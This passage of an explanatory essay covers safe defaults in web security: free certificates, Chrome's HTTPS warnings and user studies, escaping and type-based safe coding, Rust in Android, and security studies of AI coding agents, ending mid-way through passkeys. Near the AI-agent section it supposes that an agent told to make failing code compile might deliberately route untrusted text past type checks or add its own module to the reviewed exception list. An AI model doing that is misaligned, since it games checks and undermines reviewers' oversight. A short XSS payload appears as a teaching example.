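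Companies that benefit from an encrypted web cover much of the cost of the free certificates. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust were the founding sponsors. In 2018 ISRG spent about $3 million, not counting donated services, and 83% of its funding came from corporate sponsors. Its income has since become more mixed. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives unaudited figures for January to October: 40% from sponsorships, 24% from grants and 23% from contributions. This income also pays for ISRG's other projects.

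Browsers and operating systems accept certificates only from authorities on their lists, and a new authority can wait years for older devices to receive an updated list. IdenTrust, which was already on those lists, signed Let's Encrypt's own certificate, so nearly every existing browser trusted Let's Encrypt from the start. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a 2012 system for publishing keys through the DNS. No major browser supported DANE, so server owners gained nothing by adopting it, and hardly any did.

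### Phishing, dependence and failed renewals

Criminals can get free certificates too. Someone who registers a name that looks like a bank's controls that name, so they can get a valid certificate for it within minutes. Visitors who enter their passwords on the site then send them to a thief over an encrypted connection. Aas and colleagues list phishing among the problems that Let's Encrypt has not solved.

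They answer that stricter checks haven't helped either. Authorities also sell certificates that require a check of business registration papers, and more than 83% of the hundred most popular sites used them in 2019. But research found that visitors don't notice or understand the difference, and the major browsers have removed or planned to remove the special markings for these certificates. The old price didn't keep phishers out either, since GoDaddy sold a basic certificate for $69 in 2015. Denying small sites encryption to inconvenience criminals would have done more harm than good. The objection does identify a real limit, though, because a certificate protects visitors from people on the network path but not from the site itself.

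Dependence on one organisation is a harder problem. *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that at least 88% of websites use encryption and over 60% of those have certificates from Let's Encrypt. That is more than half of all websites. ISRG is also American, and US sanctions limit its service to some governments.

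Let's Encrypt has made serious mistakes. In January 2022 it had to revoke about two million certificates because of an error in its validation process. On 8 May 2026, according to the certificate consultancy Encryption Consulting, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours after finding a fault in some of its own signing certificates.

A short stoppage breaks very little, since existing certificates continue to work and clients normally renew them weeks before they expire. Mass revocation is worse because it can disable certificates that clients expect to last for weeks. After 2022 ISRG therefore developed ACME Renewal Information, a signal for clients to renew a certificate early, before it is revoked. The ACME protocol and Let's Encrypt's software are also open, so other authorities can offer the same service and site owners can switch more easily.

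Shorter lifetimes weaken part of this defence. A client that renews two thirds of the way through has 30 days to spare with a 90-day certificate, 15 with a 45-day certificate and two with a six-day one. If most sites used six-day certificates, a long outage at a certificate authority that almost nobody would notice today could break many of them. The industry is accepting this risk because shorter lifetimes also limit how long an attacker can use a stolen key.

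Failed renewals at individual sites cause the same kind of damage on a smaller scale. The evidence so far favours automation. In 2019, among the million most popular sites, 2.2% of those using Let's Encrypt were serving an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites, even though Let's Encrypt certificates lasted only 90 days. Owners who chose Let's Encrypt may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that the shorter lifetime caused more lapses.

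Automatic renewal can still fail without the site's owner noticing. Some clients renew at a fixed 60 days, which works for a 90-day certificate. With a 64-day certificate, that leaves only four days to spare, and with a 45-day certificate, visitors will see warnings for 15 days before the client tries to renew. A participant in the forum thread *Why the intermediate jump to 64 day certs* explained the intermediate step in the timetable as extra time to change those clients. Let's Encrypt advises owners to check their renewal schedules and set up alerts for missed renewals. In 2025 it stopped sending reminder emails, so an owner may now first hear about a failure from a visitor. It stopped partly because so many owners had automated renewal and partly to avoid keeping millions of email addresses.

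## How browsers moved from warning labels to asking first

A website with a certificate can still receive visitors over unencrypted HTTP, because old links and hand-typed addresses often lead to an HTTP address first. For years browsers opened that connection without asking. On 21 October 2026, Google announced that Chrome now asks all users by default before it connects to a public site without encryption.

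In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, released HTTPS Everywhere, a browser extension that switched requests to HTTPS for sites on a list. Early protection like this helped only people who had heard of it and installed it. In July 2018 Chrome began to label every HTTP page "Not secure" in the address bar for all its users, but it still loaded the page.

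*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes the label as the strongest warning a browser could give without disrupting browsing while so many sites still used HTTP. But users can overlook the label, and it appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have read or changed the data.

Sometimes the warning label never appears. When someone types a shop's address, the browser may first contact the shop over HTTP. The shop replies with a redirect to its HTTPS site, and the visitor sees only a secure page. An attacker on the network path could have answered that first request and sent the visitor somewhere else. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that software for hijacking connections like this is readily available, and that attackers have used insecure HTTP to compromise people's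 devices in a targeted attack.

In 2022 Google added an opt-in setting to Chrome called "Always Use Secure Connections". With the setting on, Chrome tries HTTPS for every connection. If the site doesn't support it, Chrome shows a warning and lets the user continue or go back. Google wanted to make this the default, but in August 2023 it said the web wasn't "quite ready" (9to5Google, 2023). A "stubborn 5-10%" of traffic still used HTTP, according to the Google announcement quoted in OSNews' *Chrome*.

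Google started with smaller groups. In 2023 it turned the protection on for members of its Advanced Protection Program, which serves people at high risk of attack, and planned to do the same for private browsing windows. In 2026 it added the more than one billion people who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing, which offers stronger protection against dangerous sites. The October change extended the protection to everyone else.

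A Chrome user who does nothing at the warning now stays off the unencrypted site, whereas before October the page would have loaded. This is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a fail-safe default. Users can bypass the warning for one site or turn the setting off. Google says Chrome is the first browser to enable such a protection by default for all users, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*.

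### Whether people heed a warning

Asking first protects people only if some of them turn back. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviewed early laboratory studies, which gave little reason to expect much from labels. Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eyes of 16 people browsing normally, and none looked at the lock icon. Egelman and others sent fake shopping emails to 60 people and observed those who followed the links. Among people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which did not interrupt them, 90% fell for the fraud. Among those who saw an interrupting warning, 45% fell for it in Internet Explorer and none did in Firefox.

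Laboratory results can exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. In another of the studies, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt therefore counted what people did during their own browsing. They used data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it, and recorded about 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. All of the warnings filled the page and allowed a bypass. The share of warnings that people clicked through varied widely:

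| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site contains malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site is a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always right. Certificate warnings were far more often false alarms.

The gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings is harder to explain. Bypassing the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks mattered much. Of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox, 84% also made the third. People also bypassed Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

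Firefox also stored a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a click-through rate of 50%, while in Chrome the same person sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked some important sites entirely when their certificates failed, so its figures left out warnings that people might have heeded. This blocking could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers' click-through rates.

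In a later trial, Google briefly showed a version of Firefox's certificate warning to Chrome users. The share who turned back rose from about 30% to 44%, so the look of the warning explained part of the gap.

### A new button and new words

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested a redesigned certificate warning in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The old warning described a certificate from an entity that the computer's operating system did not trust. The new one said "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card numbers. It also had a bright blue button for going back. To continue, users had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link.

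For a month in 2014, Google randomly assigned some users of Chrome's pre-release versions to one of four warnings. With the old text and layout, people turned back from 30.9% of warnings. New text in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%. New text in the new layout raised it to 58.3%, or to 53.3% with a yellow background instead of grey.

Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the layout. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and four months later it was still 61%.

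The warning persuaded people without teaching them much. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues showed people the text and asked whether ignoring it while checking email might let malware onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. Only 37.7% chose the correct answer, the hacker, after reading the old text, and 49.2% did after reading the new one, about the same as guessing. Most people also greatly overestimated how much data was at risk. They did rate an attack as more likely when the warning appeared on a banking site than on a film site, which is sensible because banks rarely misconfigure their certificates.

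Felt and colleagues had primarily wanted people to understand the warning, and getting them to turn back was their second choice. People may have taken the prominent button as advice, as they sometimes do with a default, and they can follow such advice even when it is wrong. The researchers could not tell real attacks from false alarms, so the 62% includes people who gave up on harmless sites.

These figures may not apply to the new HTTP warning. Its message, that the site does not support a secure connection, is less alarming, and its "Continue to site" button appears straight away. People may well click through it more often than through a certificate warning.

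### What repetition does

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation. In Chrome, 56% of certificate warnings appeared because the browser did not trust the certificate's issuer, and people clicked through 81.8% of them. They clicked through 57.4% of the much rarer warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warning faster, about half the time within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But people may instead have ignored the more common warning because it was usually harmless.

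Following the same people over time gives better evidence. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own Android phones. Each weekday the students had to choose, install and rank three apps from an online store. The store showed the permissions each app requested, and about a third of the time they included an alarming one, such as permission to delete the owner's photos. The researchers secretly ran the store, and the apps were safe.

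The students had passed a quiz on four forbidden permissions, and the instructions said that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested those permissions. At the start they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw a design whose colours, symbols or animation kept changing rejected 76%.

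A break of a day or more made students somewhat more likely to heed the next warning. In a companion experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people who looked at warnings on five consecutive days. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined overall.

The fall of 32 points is striking because the students had clear instructions and a personal reason to follow them. However, app permissions differ from browser warnings, and students paid by researchers to install apps have an unusual reason to hurry. The students saw almost five permission screens a day, whereas most Chrome users in the 2014 study saw at most one certificate warning a month, and the Chrome users' response barely changed over four months. The studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to frequency alone, but the results fit the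 idea that people keep paying attention to warnings they rarely see.

### Fewer warnings before the new default

A warning on every HTTP connection would have appeared far too often. Thompson and colleagues put the rate at about 1 in 50 page loads. Someone who opens 100 pages a day would see two warnings a day, and nearly all would be false alarms, because attackers tamper with very few HTTP connections. Google reduced the number of warnings in several ways before it changed the default.

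Once a user has allowed an HTTP site, Chrome doesn't warn them about it again unless they stay away for at least two weeks. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this shortcut of remembering an earlier answer. If an attacker starts tampering with an HTTP site that someone reads every day, Chrome won't warn that person. Google accepted this risk to reduce false alarms.

Chrome also exempts private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which many people type to reach their home router's settings. Many routers share that address, so it has no single owner who could get a certificate for it from a certificate authority. A warning would worry users about a problem that the router's owner cannot easily fix. An attacker would also have to be on the same local network to interfere, which limits the risk of the exemption. In 2024, Google first offered a version of the setting that covers only public sites,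 and this is the version it made the default.

Some public sites had a practical reason to stay on HTTP. For example, a manufacturer's device setup page may have to send unencrypted requests to a device in the customer's home. Browsers block HTTPS pages from sending such requests, so manufacturers served these pages over HTTP. Google added a permission that lets users allow an HTTPS page to reach devices on their local network, so manufacturers can encrypt the page without breaking it.

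Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Many used HTTP only for an immediate redirect to an encrypted site. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of these companies the switch wasn't especially hard but had "simply not received attention".

In a trial on a small share of users in 2025, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google's early figures from the launch, as quoted by Help Net Security, are lower. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warnings in a given week and less than 1% see three or more, with even lower rates on phones. The fall since the trial could mean that some of the companies switched, though Google may not have counted exactly the same way both times.

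If 5% of people saw a warning each week, and the chance were the same for everyone and independent from week to week, about 93% would see at least one in a year. In practice, the same people probably see most of the warnings, because some people rely on old sites. In either case, the typical user sees the warning far less often than Vance's students saw theirs. Google's figures measure how many people see a warning, but they don't measure how many turn back or avoid an attack as a result.

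### Who still sees the warnings

The two-week rule helps people who often return to the same HTTP sites, but someone who opens an old online archive twice a year will see a warning both times. In Scripting News' *Let me say this* (2026), a blogger with such an archive objects that Google's policy burdens people like him. Converting the archive to HTTPS would take more than a certificate, because its pages may include images and other content from sites that other people run, and those sites would have to support HTTPS too. He also fears that Google will invent more requirements.

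Fixing such links takes little work on a small site but a lot when there are decades of posts. The blogger's claim that nothing on such a site requires HTTPS is weaker, because an attacker can insert malicious code into any unencrypted page, however harmless the original. The archive also remains available to anyone who clicks "Continue to site". Still, some readers will turn back, and the author will lose them because of Google's decision. OSNews likewise notes that Chrome is so dominant that changes to it affect everyone on the web.

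Companies can have a similar problem with internal systems. According to ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026), a Japanese report on the change, an internal HTTP site with an ordinary domain name may still trigger the warning, because the exemption covers only local addresses and one-word names such as "intranet". Organisations that manage their employees' browsers can change the setting, and Google urged them to turn it on early to find the affected sites.

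### How much of the web uses HTTPS

Google could limit the warnings this far only because most page loads already used HTTPS. In Chrome, the share rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, depending on the operating system, and has changed little since. In Firefox, the worldwide share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and then stopped growing, according to ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt.

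Private sites explain some of the difference. ISRG suspects that they make up much of the remaining unencrypted traffic but says it knows little about that traffic. Google's data support the suspicion for Chrome. On Linux, which many web developers use, 84% of Chrome page loads use HTTPS, well below the range Google gives for its platforms generally. Excluding private sites raises the share to nearly 97% on Linux, from 95% to 98% on Windows, and to over 99% on Android and Mac.

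Private sites probably don't explain the whole gap. Chrome on Windows is at 95% even with private sites included, so Firefox users would have to visit them far more often than Chrome users do for private sites alone to bring Firefox's figure down to 80%. Geography also seems to matter, because Firefox's figure for the United States is close to 95%. The browsers may also count page loads differently. The 80% and the 99% can therefore both be right, but the 99% is a better guide to how often a Chrome user comes across an unencrypted public site.

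Both figures count page loads, so busy sites have more weight. APNIC's figure of at least 88% counts websites, with each site weighted equally.

### Why the share rose

Several changes pushed site owners towards HTTPS at about the same time. Google announced in 2014 that it would give encrypted sites a small advantage in search results. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in 2015. Over the following years, browsers limited some features, such as access to a visitor's location, to HTTPS pages. In 2018, Chrome labelled all remaining HTTP pages "Not secure".

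ISRG credits its own work with the rise in encrypted connections, and its certificates must have helped. The evidence is strongest for small sites, many of which got encryption only because their hosting company switched it on. It is weaker for page loads, since people spend much of their time on a few very large sites. Their owners could easily have paid for certificates, so they probably didn't adopt encryption because certificates became free. Search ranking, restricted features or concern about surveillance may have mattered more.

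The 2018 "Not secure" label came about three years into the rise in web encryption, so it cannot have started the rise, though site owners may have acted early because they knew the label was coming. Research on passive warnings suggests that few visitors noticed it. If the label worked, it was probably because site owners didn't want "Not secure" next to their company's name.

Much of the traffic that stayed on HTTP went to private addresses, which cannot easily get certificates, and some went through redirects, where the warning label never appeared. HTTP thus survived partly where free certificates or labels did not reach, which suggests that both contributed to the move to HTTPS. This is far from proof, because owners rarely think about redirects and router settings pages and may have left them on HTTP for that reason.

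Timing alone cannot show how much each cause mattered, because they all took effect within a few years and probably strengthened one another. A warning label puts more pressure on a site owner who can get a free certificate, and browser makers could hardly have put a warning on every HTTP site while certificates were expensive and hard to install. Google's randomised trials don't separate the causes either, because they assign different warnings to different users. Site owners decide whether to encrypt, and each owner has visitors in every group. A better test would compare similar sites whose hosting companies turned on free certificates at different times, and check whether the sites that had to wait moved to HTTPS anyway.

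## Programming frameworks in which the easy code is the safe code

HTTPS stops outsiders from changing a page on its way to a visitor, but it faithfully delivers whatever the site sends, including an attack that another visitor planted there. Suppose a photo site lets people comment on pictures. It builds each page by joining pieces of text: some HTML, the language that describes web pages, then the comment, then more HTML. Someone posts this comment:

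`Lovely! <script>stealSession()</script>`

The browser receives the page as one piece of text, with nothing to mark which part the site's programmer wrote, so it treats `<script>` in a comment as the start of a program and runs the commenter's code for everyone who opens the page. This attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS). The code has the same access to the site as the person viewing the page, so it can read their private albums or post in their name.

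A script hidden in a website comment exploits a mixture of data and instructions, as prompt injection does, but it has a reliable remedy because browsers follow a fixed grammar. The site can "escape" the comment by replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<` but never treats as the start of a tag. Visitors see the script as text, and it does not run.

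Programmers knew this and still made mistakes. *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) describes the experience of Google's security team. A large web application has hundreds or thousands of paths by which text can reach a page, and one missed escape is enough to create a flaw. The text may also come from a database, where a different user entered it months earlier, so a programmer can't tell from the code that displays it whether it is trustworthy. Training and code review reduced the number of flaws at Google but could not reliably prevent them.

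### Escaping that depends on where the text lands

Many sites build their pages from templates, which are pages with gaps for the changing parts. With automatic escaping, the template system escapes each value when inserting it, so the programmer gets the safe result without any extra work.

Escaping text by default is fail-safe, and people notice its mistakes. If the system escapes text that was supposed to contain formatting, the page shows raw tags such as `<b>`, which the programmer sees in the first test. When an escape is missing, the page looks normal until someone attacks the site.

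But replacing the same few characters everywhere does not stop every attack. Suppose commenters can also link to their own websites, and one of them enters `javascript:stealSession()` as the address. It contains none of the characters that HTML escaping replaces, so it passes through unchanged, and the browser runs the code when someone clicks the link. For a link, the system must check that the address starts with something harmless, such as `https`. Text inserted into a script or a style sheet needs different treatment. In 2014 most template systems with automatic escaping ignored these differences.

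*Compile-time Security Analysis and Optimization of Sensitive String Producers* (Samuel, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) explains how a system can choose the right treatment for each value inserted into a template. The system reads the fixed parts of the template from left to right and keeps track of its position in the grammar of HTML. A value inserted after `<a href="` will be a link address, so the system applies the matching check, then works out the position from which to continue reading. The aim is to prevent any value, however malicious, from changing the structure the programmer wrote, so that a comment inserted into a page, for example, can't close one tag and open another.

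Most values in a web application are plain text or ordinary links, which escaping handles correctly, so programmers seldom have a reason to bypass it.

### Types that only reviewed code can create

Programmers sometimes have a reason to turn escaping off. A profile page might let users write about themselves with fonts and colours, which escaping would turn into visible tags. Some template systems let the programmer switch escaping off for such a field. In Kern's example, the text comes from an editor that runs in the user's browser and is supposed to produce only harmless formatting. An attacker can skip the editor and send the server anything, and the programmers of the editor and the server may each have assumed that the other side checked the text.

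Google's approach, which it calls safe coding, removes that switch. It uses types, the categories that a programming language assigns to values, and relies on the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, to check them:

1. A special type, SafeHtml, is for text that cannot run an attacker's code when it appears on a page. Ordinary text does not have this type.
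2. Templates escape every value except SafeHtml.
3. The profile text goes through a sanitizer, a library that strips out anything that could run and returns the rest as SafeHtml.
4. Inside the library, an "unchecked conversion" declares the cleaned text to be SafeHtml. Security experts must review every use of such a conversion.
5. Automatic checks reject code that calls risky browser functions directly. The error message directs the programmer to the safe alternative.

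*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) applies the same method to databases. Programs send instructions to a database in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a visitor's input into an instruction, the visitor may be able to rewrite the instruction, an attack called SQL injection. In Kern's design, the database functions accept only a type called TrustedSqlString, which a programmer can assemble only from text written in the program itself. The program sends the visitor's input separately to fill a placeholder, so the database never interprets it as an instruction. If a programmer pastes the input into the instruction anyway, the program doesn't compile.

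These types save reviewers from having to trace every value back to its origin to tell whether a page is safe. The compiler checks most of the program, and experts concentrate on the few modules that create safe values or use risky operations. Those modules have to be on a central list that the experts control.

The list is meant to slow down anyone who wants to write risky code. Kern says this is sustainable only if the standard libraries are good enough that programmers almost never need an exception. Exceptions to the airline's rule about passenger lists had to be rare for the same reason.

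### React's bypass and the browser's own check

React, a popular library for building web interfaces, also escapes text by default. To insert raw HTML, a programmer has to use a property named `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which is easy to search for and hard for a reviewer to overlook. But the name is only a warning. Any programmer can use the property without approval, whereas Google's list requires a second person to agree, and someone who copies it from an existing file every week may stop noticing the word "dangerously".

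Trusted Types puts a similar check into the browser. Normally a script can assign any text to a page element's `innerHTML` property, and the browser will interpret it as HTML. With Trusted Types on, the browser accepts only values that come from a policy, a function that the site's developers provide, both there and at other risky points. If a developer forgets to escape some text, the result is an error instead of a possible vulnerability. Chrome added the feature in 2020, and Firefox became the last major browser to add it in February 2026.

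Websites must opt in to Trusted Types by sending two directives, according to specification.website's *Trusted Types*. In *Intent to ship*, Wang (2025) proposed turning Trusted Types on by default in Firefox, which meant only that the browser would support it. Enforcing it on every site would break many older pages that pass plain text to `innerHTML`.

The browser also doesn't check whether the policy makes input safe. According to MDN's *Trusted Types API*, the developer chooses the function, which usually sanitizes the input, so the browser would also accept a function that returned its input unchanged. Firefox now offers a simpler option, the built-in method `setHTML()`, which sanitizes HTML as it inserts it. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) recommends this method, and a strict policy can allow it while blocking the unsafe ones. Mozilla describes `setHTML()` as a new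 safer default, but programmers still have to choose it over the old `innerHTML` property, which continues to work.

### How far injection flaws fell

One of Google's largest applications, with more than 1,000 templates, switched to strict automatic escaping in early 2013. Google's bug tracker recorded 31 XSS bugs in it during 2012 and four in the year to mid-2014, with none in the last six months of that period. A second large application, still partway through the switch, went from 21 to nine. *Securing the Tangled Web* calls these counts anecdotal, because the size of a program and the training of its developers also affect them.

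The later results cover far more software. In 2025 Kern reported that hundreds of complex applications built on Google's hardened frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the past several years. Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the start, had never had an XSS report. Hundreds of applications using the safe database functions had gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection flaw.

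These are Google's own figures, from an engineer who helped develop the method, and they count only reported flaws. But Google pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and in 2014 XSS was the most common kind they found in its web applications. Since outsiders had a reason to look, the near absence of reports is hard to explain unless the flaws became very rare.

Google could enforce the method because it controls its programmers' compilers, libraries and review process. No one has that authority over the wider web. Google's *Secure by Design* notes that MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software flaws, still ranks cross-site scripting (XSS) as the top software weakness.

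### Memory-safe languages in Android

In C and C++, the programmer must keep the program within the memory it is allowed to use. If a C program tries to read the fiftieth entry of a list that has only 42, it may read whatever lies beyond the list. A similar mistake when writing to memory can let an attacker take over the program. Using memory after the program has released it is another common error.

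Memory-safe languages such as Java, Go and Rust prevent these errors unless the programmer deliberately uses the language's unsafe features. They check positions in a list while the program runs and report an error if one is out of range. Java and Go free memory only when nothing refers to it, while Rust's compiler rejects code that could use memory after it has been freed. Rust programmers can bypass these protections in a block marked `unsafe` for work such as controlling hardware, but most Rust code never needs one.

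Around 2019, Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new code in Android, its phone operating system. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that the share then fell below 20% for the first time.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code, which remained in C and C++. New and recently changed code seems to contain a disproportionate number of flaws, presumably because people have already found and fixed many of those in older code. Changing the language for new code therefore reduced flaws where they were most common. In the American pension plan, by contrast, a change for newcomers alone did much less for overall participation.

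A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so Vander Stoep compares flaws per line of code as well. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code has historically had roughly 1,000 per million. The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, and people have had less time to find problems in that code. But even if they had missed 99 out of 100, the rate would be only 20 per million.

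Rust, the safer language, also seems to have saved developers work. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review, a difference that was clearest for large changes. Developers rolled back, or withdrew, medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Having fewer rollbacks may be the largest saving, because a rollback can delay several teams and lead to new rounds of review.

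Google did not assign the work to languages at random. Starting a new component in Rust may be easier than altering an old one in C++, which could account for some of the gap. The figures also leave out the initial work of training programmers and building tools. Vander Stoep suspects that Rust's advantage in review time grew between 2023 and 2024 because the team had become more experienced. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the safe option need not be slower once a team knows Rust, which removes one of the usual reasons for bypassing a protection.

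### Old code, exceptions and shared flaws

Safe defaults for new code do not change existing code. Kern accepts that converting an old section may not be worth the effort if a team has already reviewed and tested it thoroughly. The remaining risk in that section then depends on how good the review was.

Exceptions can also spread through a program without anyone intending it. Kern describes a function that fetches items from a database and pastes its caller's search condition into the SQL instruction. The function is as risky as the database command inside it, but its name doesn't indicate this, and programmers may call it from dozens of places. In Google's experience, even medium-sized projects need automatic checks to prevent violations.

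About 4% of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, and the one potential vulnerability came from such code. It was in CrabbyAVIF, a library for AVIF images, and could have let a program write past the end of its memory. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, would also have stopped an attacker from exploiting it, because Scudo puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory. The error caused a crash in one of these zones, which helped developers find it. Phone makers can still replace Scudo, but Google is trying to make it mandatory.

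A flaw in a shared framework affects everyone who relies on the framework to be safe. On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported one in React Server Components, a feature that runs parts of a React application on the server. React translated incoming requests into function calls, and an attacker could, without logging in, craft a request that made the server run the attacker's code. The flaw was unrelated to escaping, which still worked as intended. React (2025) gave it a severity of 10.0, the highest possible score.

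An application that supported Server Components could be vulnerable even if its developers had never written a function for browsers to call. Several other frameworks, including Next.js and React Router, contained or depended on the faulty code. Snyk's *Security Advisory* (2025) said the attack worked reliably in default configurations. Developers who used the standard setup therefore got the flaw along with the protections.

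The React team published one fix for everybody on 3 December, four days after the report, but every owner of an affected application had to install it. Let's Encrypt, by contrast, could withdraw its faulty domain check centrally. Until owners upgraded, some hosting companies blocked attacks, although React warned owners not to rely on this. The official US list of exploited vulnerabilities, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-55182*, records the flaw's use in ransomware attacks.

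If every team wrote its own framework instead, hundreds of them would repeat the mistakes that automatic escaping prevents, and most would have nobody like Davidson examining their code. Shared frameworks replace many separate flaws with a few that affect a great many sites at once, so site owners need a way to install fixes quickly.

### Code that AI models write

A person can now describe a web application to an AI agent and publish the result without reading the code. The agent chooses the framework, the libraries and their settings. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested how Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI make these choices.

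Each agent built applications from 100 descriptions, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, including escaped output, database queries with placeholders and secure cookies. Andročec ran the same automated scanners on all 400 applications.

Without the extra paragraph, the scanners reported about 20 possible flaws per application. With it, they reported 13 or 14, a 35% reduction after statistical adjustment, and the reduction was about the same for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. The agents could evidently write many of the protections but left them out unless asked, so users had to know enough to request them.

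Most of the improvement was in settings, such as missing security headers and weak cookie options. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), an earlier study of 12 applications written by Claude Code, confirmed 75 flaws after a review of the scanners' findings. Forty-eight were configuration errors, though the test setup inflated that number, and only four were injection flaws. Framework defaults may explain part of this pattern. An agent that uses a modern template system gets escaping automatically, whereas many frameworks leave security headers to the programmer. Neither study tested this explanation.

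*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed applications it examined, and injection was among the main risks. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) detected no weakness in 87.9% of AI-written files on GitHub. Both results can be true because an application contains many files, and a single bad one can make it vulnerable.

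The security paragraph in the 400-application experiment also led agents to use roughly twice as many outside packages, from about three per application to more than six. In the JavaScript applications, high-severity warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. The number of warnings per package did not increase, so the rise came from using more packages. Some of the packages were unnecessary. When the description mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of the applications with the security paragraph still included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 45% without it.

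The choice of package made a large difference to the number of security warnings. To protect passwords, many agents used `bcrypt`, whose installation brought in build tools with published flaws, while others used `bcryptjs`, which does the same job without those tools. The twelve applications that used only alternatives of this kind had no high-severity package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the problematic packages averaged 5.1. Andročec made this comparison after seeing the data, and twelve is a small number, but the result suggests naming the library as well as the protection in the instructions.

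Samuel and colleagues propose building the choice of how to escape text into the programming language. A programmer or AI model would write `html` in front of a piece of text, and an expert-written library would handle the escaping. The model would need one short rule instead of the details of every context, and the compiler's error messages would show exactly where it had made a mistake.

Safe coding assumes that developers won't deliberately bypass its checks, which may not be true of AI agents. Kern admits that a determined programmer could get untrusted text past the SQL type by rebuilding it letter by letter from approved characters. He considers this a minor problem at Google because trusted developers are very unlikely to write such obviously inappropriate code. An agent told to make a failing program compile might be more likely to try it, or might add its own module to the list of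 exceptions if it is allowed to edit that list.

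## Passkeys as the first sign-in option

Automatic escaping protects people who have never heard of it. Sign-in is harder to change without users' help, because they have to prove who they are and nearly all already have a password for that. A hosting company can turn on HTTPS for every visitor at once, but each user has to create a passkey before using one.

A passkey is a pair of keys for one website. The site holds the public key. The user keeps the private key, which makes signatures and never goes to the site.

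### Registration and sign-in, step by step

Suppose someone opens an account at example.com and accepts the offer of a passkey:

1. The site sends the browser a random value, called a challenge, together with its domain name.
2. The browser checks that the name fits the address of the open page and passes the request to an authenticator. This can be a separate security key or software built into a phone or laptop.
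3. The user approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device checks this itself and sends none of it to the site.
4. The authenticator creates the pair of keys, files the private key under example.com and returns the public key.
5. The site saves the public key with the account.

At the next sign-in the site sends a new challenge. The browser writes the challenge and the address of the open page into a short record, C. Once the user approves, the authenticator computes

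signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C)).

Here SHA-256 condenses the record to a short code, A is a block of data that includes a similar code for the domain name, and ‖ joins the two. The site checks the signature with the public key it saved, then checks that the record contains its own address and the challenge it just sent. A recorded signature won't work later because the next challenge will be different.

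Suppose a fake email leads the user to examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The user may not notice, but the browser looks for a passkey filed under examp1e.com and finds none. The attacker can fetch a genuine challenge from example.com and relay it to the user, but the browser won't let a page at one domain request a signature for another.

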